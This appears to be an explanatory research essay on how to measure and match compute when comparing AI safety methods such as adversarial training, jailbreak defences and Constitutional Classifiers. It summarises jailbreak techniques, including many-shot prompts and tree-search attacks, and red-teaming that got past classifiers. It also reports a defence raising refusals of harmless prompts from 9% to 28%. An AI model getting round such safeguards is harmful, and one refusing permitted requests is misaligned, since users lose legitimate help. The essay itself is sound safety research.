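# Choosing the unit of compute when comparing AI safety methods

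## What it means to give two safety methods the same compute

Developers use many methods to keep language models from doing harm, such as telling someone how to make a weapon. Nearly all of these safety methods use compute, the work processors do to train or run a model. Some use it once, before anyone uses the model, while others add to the compute needed for every answer. Almost any method works better with more compute, so researchers comparing two methods try to give both the same amount.

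When a paper reports that a new method beats a baseline "at equal compute", the two methods may have trained on the same amount of text, done the same amount of arithmetic, or used the same machine for the same number of hours. Methods that are equal in one of these respects are often unequal in the others. The quantity that a comparison holds equal is its unit of matching.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a paper on model design rather than safety, shows how the unit of compute determines what a method is compared with. It tests looping, which means running the input through some of a model's layers more than once in the hope of better answers. Each looped model is compared with two baselines. The first is the same model without the loop, on the same budget of tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes as one item). This baseline does less arithmetic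 than the looped model. The second is the most accurate unlooped run, at any token budget, that does no more arithmetic than the looped model. At equal arithmetic, looping had no significant lead at any budget in the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

### Where safety methods spend compute

The earliest point to apply a safety method is the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents relevant to biological weapons. Its most compute-intensive filter flagged suspect documents using a list of 6,178 terms, then used a small classifier to select which of them to remove. Building and running this filter added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations in the training run. That figure excludes work done on CPUs, so it doesn't count the search for listed terms.

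In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model a little further on examples of good behaviour. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from a public safety dataset.

At each training step, adversarial training searches for a disturbance that makes the model fail, then updates the model to withstand it. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the search disturbs the model's internal activations rather than the words of the prompt. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of LAT's compute.

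Other methods use compute after somebody asks a question. The model can reason for longer before it answers. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that this made smaller open-source reasoning models more resistant to some attacks, but less resistant when the attacker could read the reasoning. The model can also write several answers and let a second model choose among them. *Saffron-1* (2025) compares sampling and search methods of this kind by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply.

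Finally, a separate classifier can monitor the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on such a system, whose first generation added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. One of the paper's more efficient designs has two stages. A light classifier runs on all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier, which uses roughly three times as much compute per exchange. The light classifier still accounts for about 77% of the system's compute because it runs on every exchange.

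Filtering, fine-tuning and adversarial training use compute once, while longer reasoning and extra answers use more compute on every query. A classifier uses compute once for training and again each time it runs.

### Six units and two forms of comparison

Researchers count these costs in six main units.

| Unit | What one of them is | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | One floating-point operation: an addition or multiplication of two numbers | Time the processor spends waiting, for example for data from memory |
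| Training tokens | One token that the model reads during training | The size of the model, and everything after training |
| Forward passes | One run of the model on an input to get its output | The size of the model and the length of the input |
| Samples | One complete answer that the model generates | The length of the answer, and any second model that scores it |
| Wall-clock time | One second or hour between start and finish | The number of machines at work |
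| Dollars | One dollar of the bill for hardware | The reasons for the price, such as a good contract |

FLOPs here means floating-point operations, not floating-point operations per second. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) point out in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* that the unit has no formal, universal definition, and that counts often also include divisions and other functions.

Measuring compute by time requires the most care. Many papers use the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, however busy it is. This unit at least accounts for the number of processors. For a deployed model, researchers must also choose between latency (how long one user waits) and throughput (how much the machine handles per second across all users). A machine that finishes a batch of 100 requests in one second has a latency of one second and a throughput of 100 requests per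 second. A safety method that generates eight answers in parallel may barely change the latency while using much of the throughput.

A compute budget can also affect which methods get proposed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems proposed 1,601 ways of fine-tuning a model for safety, each limited to one GPU and about 30 minutes. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, made up 56% of the proposals. Reinforcement learning was rare, which the paper attributes to this limit. A budget in training tokens might have allowed more of it, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers to learn from.

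Once researchers have chosen a unit of compute, they can fix the budget and compare the safety each method reaches, or fix the level of safety and compare the compute each method needs to reach it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take the second approach from the attacker's side, measuring the FLOPs at which an attack first succeeds on half of the harmful requests. Fixing the level of safety is more informative when both methods are near perfect at the chosen budget, because fixing the budget would then show a tie.

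### From samples to dollars

Few papers measure FLOPs directly. Most use an estimate from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) that needs only the number of parameters N (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and the number of tokens T.

- Forward pass: 2NT FLOPs
- Full backward pass: 4NT FLOPs
- Training pass, which is one of each: 6NT FLOPs

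The forward figure comes from matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each quantity would change the error. This takes two matrix products per layer, each as large as the forward one. For a single layer with n parameters, *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts 2n FLOPs for the forward pass, 2n for the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and 2n for the gradient with respect to its weights.

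If the weights stay frozen, the last of these products is unnecessary and the backward pass takes only about 2NT. The weights are frozen during the search in adversarial training, because the search uses the gradient to improve the attack rather than the model. He and colleagues therefore count 4NT for a forward and backward pass in the search, provided the gradient runs through the whole model. The same two passes take 6NT when they update all the weights. So one method can use 50% more arithmetic than another with the same number of passes, on the same model and text.

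The estimates have other weaknesses. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the context, the text the model is attending to. By their formula, this part is about 4% of the forward pass for the *Deep Ignorance* models, which handle 2,048 tokens at a time. At 49,000 tokens it would be as large as the 2N term, so the omission matters when estimating compute for a method that relies on long reasoning. The estimates also depend on what N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted them.

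Training software can also do some of the work twice, because many programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them for the backward pass. The extra forward pass brings the total to about 8NT, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains. *Deep Ignorance* measured 8.32NT in its own runs, so the textbook 6NT would have been 28% too low.

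That project published enough figures to trace most of the conversion from training text to dollars. Its pretraining set had about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or some 1,220 tokens per document. A final phase added 50 billion tokens. With 6.86 billion parameters and 8.32 FLOPs per parameter and token, the 550 billion tokens come to 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs. Each processor ran at 558 trillion FLOPs per second, 56% of the manufacturer's peak figure, which gives 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 processors. The dollar cost of one run is less certain, because the $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $47,000.

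For a method that works at deployment, the conversion starts with samples. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes eight answers of 500 tokens each, or 4,000 tokens in total. At 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, this takes 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, not counting the compute for reading the prompt or choosing among the answers. Converting FLOPs into seconds is harder than for training, since generation speed depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an index that rates inference hardware on memory, communication between chips, and FLOPs per second.

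Each conversion in the chain is a multiplication: samples by tokens per sample, tokens by FLOPs per token, FLOPs by seconds per FLOP, and seconds by dollars per second. A conversion is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two methods only if the conversion factor is the same for both. If the factors differ, the ranking may change, depending on how large the original gap was. A reversal is a change in ranking caused only by the change of unit.

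Ehghaghi et al. argue that rankings in FLOPs carry over to energy, time and dollars because a factor specific to the hardware or the contract connects them. This is right when both methods share the same factor, but they don't always. He et al. timed their lower-compute variant of LAT against the original. On Pythia-1.4B, the variant needed 31.5% fewer FLOPs and 31.8% less time, but on Qwen2.5-3B it needed 41% fewer FLOPs and only 12.7% less time. He et al. attribute the gap to fixed overheads, such as the time it takes to start each operation on the GPU. The variant was still faster, but a method that needed only 10% fewer FLOPs could easily have saved no time.

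### The Efficiency Misnomer

Researchers who compare model architectures have already run into this problem. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), the standard reference, compared architectures by number of parameters, FLOPs and speed, and found that the three measures ranked the same models differently.

Two of their examples are variants of the transformer, the usual design for language models. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at successive layers. It looks efficient for its number of parameters but much less so in FLOPs, because reusing a parameter takes as much arithmetic as using a new one. The Switch Transformer has a very large number of parameters, divided among "experts", and sends each input through only a few of them. It does worse than an ordinary transformer for its parameter count, but it offers a very good trade-off between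 quality and either FLOPs or speed.

In the third example, Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small vision model in two ways, by adding layers and by making the existing ones wider. A deep model with 48 layers and a wide model had roughly the same number of parameters and FLOPs, and the deep model clearly performed better on those measures. The wide model was not necessarily worse when they were compared by milliseconds per image, because layers have to run one after another, whereas the work within a wide layer can run in parallel.

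Matching compute can also fail in a cruder way, by producing a baseline that nobody would choose to build. The paper describes a comparison in which researchers shrank the baseline until it used as much compute as their new architecture. This left the baseline with 20 million parameters, while the new model had 425 million.

Dehghani and colleagues also warn that researchers can game training time as a metric. A training recipe that lowers the learning rate early makes a model improve quickly and then stall, while a slower recipe ends up with a better model. The first recipe will look better to anyone who stops training early. Similarly, a method that reaches a given quality twice as fast as another is not necessarily faster at reaching a slightly higher quality, and may never reach it.

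They therefore object to the very common claim that a method does almost as well as its rival with far less compute. The claim is not valid if nobody tuned the rival to save compute, because the rival might also have used much less with only a small loss in quality.

On Llama-3.1-8B, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, He and colleagues report that a strong attack succeeds 2% of the time against ordinary LAT, which uses 167.0 trillion FLOPs per training step. Against their own variant, which uses 139.8 trillion, it succeeds 15% of the time. They acknowledge the loss of robustness and call the trade-off favourable. But the search takes about two-thirds of LAT's compute, or roughly 14 trillion FLOPs for each of its eight search steps. Ordinary LAT with six search steps would therefore use about the same compute as the new variant, so it is the right baseline for a comparison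 matched on FLOPs. It would not be surprising if the attack succeeded less than 15% of the time against this baseline, given the 2% rate with eight steps, but this would need to be tested.

Later measurements strengthened the case against relying on a single unit. Bartoldson and colleagues split the large matrix multiplications in ResNet-50, a widely used image model, into smaller ones. The FLOP count fell significantly, but the running time went up. They found that time and FLOPs do not reliably move in the same direction for small matrices.

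These results from Dehghani and Bartoldson all concern architectures, and it is unclear how far they carry over to safety methods. Dehghani and colleagues note that most cost measures correlate when the models belong to one family. This probably holds for two ways of fine-tuning the same model, so the choice of unit may matter little when comparing them. The choice probably matters more when comparing fine-tuning with a classifier that reads every conversation, because the two do different kinds of work, at different times, and possibly on different hardware.

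## Recording what each method spends, and adding one-time to per-query costs

Before choosing a unit, researchers can record raw counts of everything each method uses, such as documents filtered, tokens trained on, answers generated, classifier calls and hours of human work. Raw counts are best because readers can convert them into FLOPs, hours or dollars later but can't recover them from a single total. Researchers should also mark each count as one-time or per-query, since only per-query counts grow with use.

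*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a paper on sorting text into categories, is a good example of reporting both one-time and per-query compute. Before deployment, a language model studies past mistakes and writes rules for telling similar categories apart. On one dataset this took 10.09 million input tokens and 1.95 million output tokens. Adding the relevant rules to each later query lengthens the prompt from 1,402 tokens to 10,144 and raises the latency from 425 to 1,238 milliseconds. Because the paper reports both preparation and prompt length in tokens, a reader can calculate that the extra prompt tokens exceed the preparation total after about 1,400 queries.

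Safety papers often record only the one-time compute or only the per-query compute. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It measures efficiency by the number of parameters in the defences and the delay they add to a response. Neither measure includes the compute used for training, so two defences of the same size and delay score the same even if one took a month to train and the other an hour.

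### A cost table for three defences

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use compute once with methods that use it on every query. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples ("shots") of harmful questions and answers before asking the real question. The paper's defence, SafeEnd, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds one more example after the question, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses.

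They compare it with two methods that do change the weights. MTSA, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in the paper of that name, trains an attacking model and the target model against each other over several rounds. MUSE, by Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses a tree search to find conversations that lead the target into a harmful answer, then trains the target to prefer a safe answer at the risky points. Their papers supply most of a cost table:

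| Row | MTSA | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding attacks | 600 attack targets in each of 3 rounds, up to 5 turns per conversation | Tree search with a 30-billion-parameter attacker, up to 5 turns per conversation | None |
| Training | 3 epochs per round, on attacker and target | 3 epochs, on the target | None |
| Judges | A reward model and a safety classifier | GPT-4o, scoring the target's answers | None |
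| Extra text per query | None | None | One 16-word example |
| Human labour | A few hand-written attacks of each type | 3 annotators, 500 responses | None |

Researchers should state which model each call count refers to. Yan and colleagues report that a successful attack on Llama-3-8B took 12 model calls on average. A call to their attacker model takes almost four times as much arithmetic as a call to Llama-3-8B for the same length of text. It is also unclear whether the average includes calls made during the 64% of attacks that failed.

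Chen and colleagues took SafeEnd's example from an earlier paper on one-shot safety training and call it "universally optimized", so someone used compute to find it. SafeEnd's column leaves out that compute, but anyone who adopts the method today can reuse the example without repeating the search.

### Which costs to count

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission have published rules for a related problem, counting the compute used to train a model. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives its rules in its *Issue Brief*. The European Commission (2025) includes its rules in guidelines for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Both sets of rules exist because policymakers use training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do.

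The official rules mostly depend on whether a computation made the model more capable, so a comparison of safety methods can't copy them unchanged. Someone choosing between two defences wants to know how much compute each would use. For this comparison, it is reasonable to count only the compute that the developer would not have used without the method.

**Data generation and filtering.** The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer had to generate them all to pick the best 10. There is some reason to exclude discarded data from the count for a general training run, since developers generate data for many purposes and much of it never reaches the final model. That reason is weak for a safety method that generates attacks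 for its own use.

The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This suits a developer who downloads a safety dataset, but it would understate the compute the dataset's creators used, which can be large. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% of its pretraining budget, though they call this an extreme case.

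Guo and colleagues' comparison of MTSA with a baseline that trains only on the last turn of each conversation shows how much this row can matter. MTSA uses 1,176 training tokens, 34% fewer than the baseline's 1,792. But it also generates 982 tokens to learn from, which brings its total to 2,158, or 20% more than the baseline. (The paper gives the increase as 16.96%, which is the difference divided by MTSA's own total.) If each training token counts three times as much as a generated one, as it does in the standard FLOP estimate, MTSA uses about 16% less compute than the baseline. Readers can check this only because Guo and colleagues published the two counts separately.

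**Training passes.** Nobody disputes that training passes count, but it is less clear whether to count recomputation, the repeated forward passes that save memory. Both sets of rules exclude it because it does nothing for the model's capabilities. A lab with more memory might not need it at all, which is a good reason not to count it toward the method's compute. But some methods need more memory than others. MUSE, for instance, scores each answer against a frozen copy of the model during training. If a method requires recomputation on hardware where the method it is compared with would not, the extra passes are part of the compute it uses. They belong on a separate line, with the hardware listed beside them.

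**Attack search inside training.** The Commission leaves out purely diagnostic red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model only to find its weaknesses. Adversarial training also searches for attacks, but the model trains on what the search finds, so the search should count in full. In latent adversarial training, the search takes about two-thirds of the compute, so leaving it out would understate the method's compute by a factor of about three.

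The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during training, or the larger "parent" models that smaller models learn to imitate. Epoch AI considers this a serious gap. It gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the parent.

For safety methods, it helps to separate the compute used to train a judge from the compute used to run it. MUSE's total should include the calls to GPT-4o during the search, since they are part of running MUSE, but not the training of GPT-4o, which OpenAI would have done regardless. Yan and colleagues also use GPT-4o to grade the finished model, and those calls belong to the experiment rather than the defence. If researchers train a judge specially for one method, the method's total should include all the compute used to train and run that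 judge.

The teacher model is sometimes unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on scores from a larger classifier, but found that the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

**Tuning and failed runs.** When counting compute, the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model, and the Commission excludes exploratory work that improves the model only through what the researchers learned. These exclusions make sense for someone adopting a finished method, who can copy the published settings. But they understate the compute a method needs if its settings have to be found again for every new model.

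Tuning can take a substantial amount of compute. To decide how many examples to start the MTSA attacker on, Guo and colleagues tried four amounts and ran a round of training for each, while the final method has only three rounds. Researchers should at least report the number of runs behind each result, for the baseline as well as for their own method, because a method tuned over fifty runs will tend to beat one tuned over two, even if the final runs used identical compute.

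**Extra tokens per query.** Input and output tokens need separate counts, because generating text is usually slower and more expensive than reading it. The position of the extra text also matters, because a provider can process a fixed text at the start of every prompt once and store the result (prompt caching). This doesn't work for SafeEnd, whose example comes after the user's question. Moving the example to the start would allow caching but weaken the defense. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 58% of the time with the example at the start and 4.2% with it at the end.

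**Classifier calls.** The Frontier Model Forum's rules count a chat model and a separate safety filter as two models, so the filter's compute is not added to the chat model's. A comparison of safety methods that used this rule would leave out the filter's compute. The table should include the compute for the filter's training and its calls, along with the share of traffic it processes.

**Human labour** is the hardest row to convert into compute and probably the one that papers omit most often, though it can easily be the largest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe inviting 405 people to attack a prototype of the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Later testing of the same kind found attacks that get past the classifiers, and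 Anthropic redesigned the system in response. Such testing therefore seems to be part of development, which is a reason not to exclude the hours as evaluation, the way the Commission excludes evaluation compute. It seems best to report them in their own row without converting them into FLOPs.

Even a careful table will contain estimates. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in reported training compute, while the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. An error of 30% could account for the entire 20% difference in total tokens between MTSA and its baseline.

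### The break-even volume

With the table complete, the one-time and per-query costs can go into a single sum, as long as both are in the same unit. If a method costs F once and c on every query, its total cost after V queries is F + cV. Suppose method A has the higher one-time cost and method B the higher per-query cost. Their totals are equal when

F_A + c_A V = F_B + c_B V

and solving for V gives the break-even volume:

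V = (F_A − F_B) / (c_B − c_A)

Method A uses less total compute than method B only when the number of queries exceeds the break-even volume. If one method has both lower one-time compute and lower per-query compute, it uses less in total at any volume, so there is no break-even volume.

Chen and colleagues report that training Llama-3.1-8B takes 5.5 hours with MTSA and 4.2 hours with MUSE, and that neither method adds time to queries. SafeEnd needs no training but adds about 0.05 seconds to a query with 64 shots. Since 5.5 hours is 19,800 seconds, SafeEnd's added time equals MTSA's training time after 19,800 / 0.05 = 396,000 such queries.

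They also timed three other defences that work at deployment. In-Context Defense inserts ten safety examples into the prompt. PPL-Filter runs an extra forward pass to measure how unusual the text is. Goal Prioritization, as they describe it, generates five candidate answers and ranks them.

| Defence | Added time per query | Break-even with MTSA | Break-even with MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd | 0.05 s | 396,000 queries | 302,400 queries |
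| In-Context Defense | 0.3 s | 66,000 | 50,400 |
| PPL-Filter | 0.9 s | 22,000 | 16,800 |
| Goal Prioritization | 7.5 s | 2,640 | 2,016 |

These volumes are probably too low, because Chen and colleagues do not say how many GPUs the training hours cover. Guo and colleagues used a cluster of eight GPUs. If the 5.5 hours were on all eight, MTSA took 44 GPU-hours, and SafeEnd breaks even with it at about 3.2 million queries, assuming that a query occupies one GPU. Yan and colleagues list 40 GPUs but don't say which runs used them. If MUSE took 4.2 hours on all 40, SafeEnd would break even with it at 12.1 million queries. Neither group trained Llama-3.1-8B, so Chen and colleagues presumably ran the training again, possibly on different hardware.

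Two other uncertainties have the same effect. A deployed GPU usually serves many users at once, so a 0.05-second delay for one user takes less than 0.05 seconds of GPU time. The 5.5 hours also may not include generating the attack conversations, which Guo and colleagues say takes a long time.

A bigger problem is that the formula compares only the methods' compute, when they also differ in safety. Across the eight combinations of attack and benchmark that Chen and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 76.7% with no defence, 33.3% with MTSA, 30.3% with MUSE and 2.8% with SafeEnd. Goal Prioritization averages about 64% on the same tests. It uses less compute than MTSA below 2,640 queries and more above that, but it is much less safe at any volume.

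Above a volume of 396,000, MTSA uses less total compute than SafeEnd but is less safe, so that figure is not the volume at which a provider should switch to MTSA. A matched comparison would first train MTSA until it reached 2.8%, if it can get there, and then use the higher training compute in the formula. The gap in safety might shrink against attackers who know about the appended example, and Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive adversaries. The methods also differ in how they treat harmless requests. MUSE raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts from 9% to 28%, while SafeEnd left it almost unchanged at 9.2%.

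Suppose the methods were equally safe. A research paper might test each defence on 3,000 queries. SafeEnd would add 150 seconds in total, compared with 5.5 hours to train MTSA, so the paper would correctly report that SafeEnd took less than 1% of the time. For a provider that answers a billion queries, SafeEnd would add 50 million seconds, or almost 14,000 hours, which is about 2,500 times as long as training MTSA.

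The number of GPUs doesn't affect either conclusion, because 3,000 queries is far below every estimate of SafeEnd's break-even volume and a billion is far above. It would matter to a company with a few million queries. Test set size matters more when researchers compare Goal Prioritization with MTSA, because the break-even volume falls within the range of ordinary test sets. Goal Prioritization would use less compute than MTSA over 2,000 test queries but more over 3,000.

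A provider also has to spend the one-time compute again whenever it replaces the model, so that compute should be spread over the queries each version will answer, not all the queries the company will ever receive. A provider can sometimes share part of it across several models. Yan and colleagues generated their training data by attacking Llama-3-8B, then used it to train that model and two others. After training, the success rate of MUSE's own attack fell from 36% to 1.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family. Reusing the data saves compute, but the second model may not end up as safe as the first.

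### Overhead as a percentage of serving compute

Companies that run large models tend to report the extra compute a defence needs as a percentage of the compute they already use to answer queries. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The first version uses one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output, and Sharma and colleagues put its overhead at 23.7%.

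The published percentage is an estimate from Anthropic's list prices, not a measurement on a running system. It is based on 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million input tokens. An average exchange therefore cost about 6.7 cents, and reading it with the classifiers added about 1.6 cents, which gives roughly the published percentage.

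The 23.7% overhead is a ratio of prices, and it depends on the traffic. The classifiers read text but write almost none, so they add a larger percentage to the price when prompts are long and answers are short. At the same prices, an exchange with 1,000 tokens each way has an overhead of about 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues report the later versions on a different scale, with the overhead of the previous generation set to 100:

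| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input, which makes disguised requests easier to spot. The production system replaces the cascade's light first classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. An earlier post on Anthropic's alignment blog explored the same idea with a method that added only one layer's worth of compute.

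Comparing the exchange classifier with the cascade comes close to a comparison at fixed safety, since attackers found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate in both. The cascade needed 5.4 times less compute, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which came with a newer model and better software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design. The vulnerability rates are also rough, because they are based on two vulnerabilities for the exchange classifier, five for the cascade and one for the production system.

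The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which itself used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead on serving compute at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", not the 3.5% that the 3.5 in the table might suggest.

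That condition matters because the percentage depends on the model being guarded. If a classifier adds 23.7% to the compute used by one model, the same classifier adds less than 5% to a model that uses five times as much. The fall from 23.7% to 1% therefore reflects both a defence that uses less compute and a change of guarded model. A compute table would separate the two by listing the classifier's own tokens or FLOPs per query beside the size of the guarded model.

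The percentage also leaves out all one-time work, including generating the synthetic training data, training the classifiers and the thousands of hours of red-teaming. Using a probe takes less compute per query but may even increase some of this work, because a probe reads the activations of one model and will generally need retraining for the next, while a separate classifier can guard several models.

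The break-even formula still works when the per-query cost is given as a percentage, but it gives an amount of serving spending instead of a number of queries. If a one-time method costs F and its rival adds a fraction p to the serving bill, the two cost the same once the bill reaches F/p. A $1 million safety training programme would break even with a 23.7% overhead after the provider had spent $4.2 million on serving, and with a 1% overhead after $100 million.

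## Matching on FLOPs

Safety methods often mix several kinds of work. One method might train a model with 8 billion parameters, sample answers from it and have a judge with 70 billion parameters score them. FLOPs put all of this work in a common unit, which counts of tokens, passes or samples don't do. By the standard estimates, a training token takes three times as many FLOPs as a token that the same model reads or writes, and a token that the judge reads takes almost nine times as many as one that the smaller model writes.

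Seconds and dollars also cover every kind of work, but they depend on factors unrelated to the method. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, ran the same models on the same GPU with different software. When the GPU handled one input at a time, a program built for deployment gave an average speed-up of 71% over PyTorch, which most researchers use. A comparison in seconds can therefore favour whichever method was implemented more efficiently.

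Ehghaghi and colleagues make a similar argument. The choice of GPU, code and batch size can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder. Counting FLOPs lets them add up the compute used for the target model's answers, the attacker model's rewrites, the judge's verdicts and any gradient steps. A reader can check that total from model sizes and token counts without owning the hardware, and it stays valid when new chips come out.

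All of this seems right, but the further claim that FLOP rankings carry over to time and dollars is weak, because the conversion factor from FLOPs to time or dollars often differs between safety methods.

### Reading and writing at different speeds

The machine time per FLOP differs most clearly between reading text and writing it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds for a DeepSeek model on machines with eight H100 GPUs each. A machine reading prompts handled 52,300 tokens per second, while one writing answers handled 22,300. A token takes roughly the same arithmetic either way, so each FLOP took about 2.3 times as much machine time when writing as when reading.

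That is enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose one defence has a second copy of the model read and check 2,000 tokens of conversation, while another has the model write 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning. The first uses twice as many FLOPs, but at the speeds above it takes 38 milliseconds of machine time and the second takes 45.

The reason is that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and fetching has its own top speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard way to model this, called the roofline:

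achievable speed = min(peak FLOPs per second, bytes fetched per second × FLOPs per byte)

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it fetches. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOPs per second and fetch 3,350 gigabytes per second. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) calculates that a task therefore needs an arithmetic intensity of about 295 FLOPs per byte to use the chip's full computing speed.

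*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works out what this means for language models. A parameter in the usual 16-bit format takes up two bytes, and the model uses it in two FLOPs per token. Fetching it for a single token therefore gives one FLOP per byte, and fetching it once for 300 tokens gives 300. All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so the model can process them together, and a few hundred are enough to keep the chip busy. Training handles even more tokens at a time, so prompt reading and training are both usually limited by arithmetic.

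When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so for a single conversation the chip generates only one token each time it reads the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, which limits a model of that size to about 42 tokens per second for one user. At two bytes per parameter, such a model has 40 billion parameters. The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.08 milliseconds, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

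Providers reduce the waiting by batching, which means writing for many users at once so that one fetch of the parameters serves them all. On the Google chip in the textbook's example, this takes about 240 simultaneous conversations. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, which stores numbers for each earlier token so that the model needn't process the text again, because each conversation has its own cache and the model reads all of it for every new token. In the textbook's basic design, the chip does about one FLOP per byte of cache it reads, however many users share it.

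Arithmetic units can be mostly idle even on a busy machine. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives the example of 64 conversations on an H20, a chip with much less arithmetic capacity than the H100. The work involves about 11 FLOPs per byte moved from memory, but the chip needs 74 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. So when memory runs at 80% of its top speed, the arithmetic units run at 12% of theirs.

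However, a chip's specifications are not enough to predict the factor. The H20 needs fewer FLOPs per byte to stay busy than the H100, so the gap between reading and writing should be smaller on it. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 tokens per second for reading and 5,700 for writing on H20 machines, a ratio of 2.9, compared with 2.3 in the H100 test. The H20 test used prompts about twice as long and a different software setup, which may explain the larger gap.

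Ehghaghi and colleagues list as a limitation that FLOPs may not reflect memory bandwidth, latency or how much of the work can run in parallel. This hardly matters when every attack in a comparison has the same mix of processing input and generating text, but it matters more when one attack mostly runs gradient steps and another mostly generates text.

### Adding memory to the count

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, propose a unit that includes memory access, which they call equivalent FLOPs or eFLOPs. They apply it to two ways of spending more compute on a question: letting the model reason for longer, and sampling more answers. For a model with N parameters that reads a prompt of p tokens and writes K answers of L tokens each, the cost is

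eFLOPs = C_comp + I × C_mem

C_comp = 2NKL + 2rKpLD + rKL²D

C_mem = 2pLD + KL²D

- 2NKL is the usual estimate for a forward pass, applied to the KL tokens that the model writes.
- 2rKpLD is the arithmetic of attending to the prompt. D is how many numbers the cache holds per token, and r is how many of the model's attention heads share each of them.
- rKL²D is the arithmetic of attending to the answer so far. Length enters as a square because the thousandth token attends to the 999 before it.
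- 2pLD is the number of bytes fetched from the prompt's cache, at two bytes per number. There is no K because all the answers can share one copy.
- KL²D is the number of bytes fetched from the answers' own caches, which they can't share.
- I is the arithmetic intensity of the hardware, or the FLOPs a chip could have done in the time it takes to fetch one byte. It converts bytes into FLOPs.

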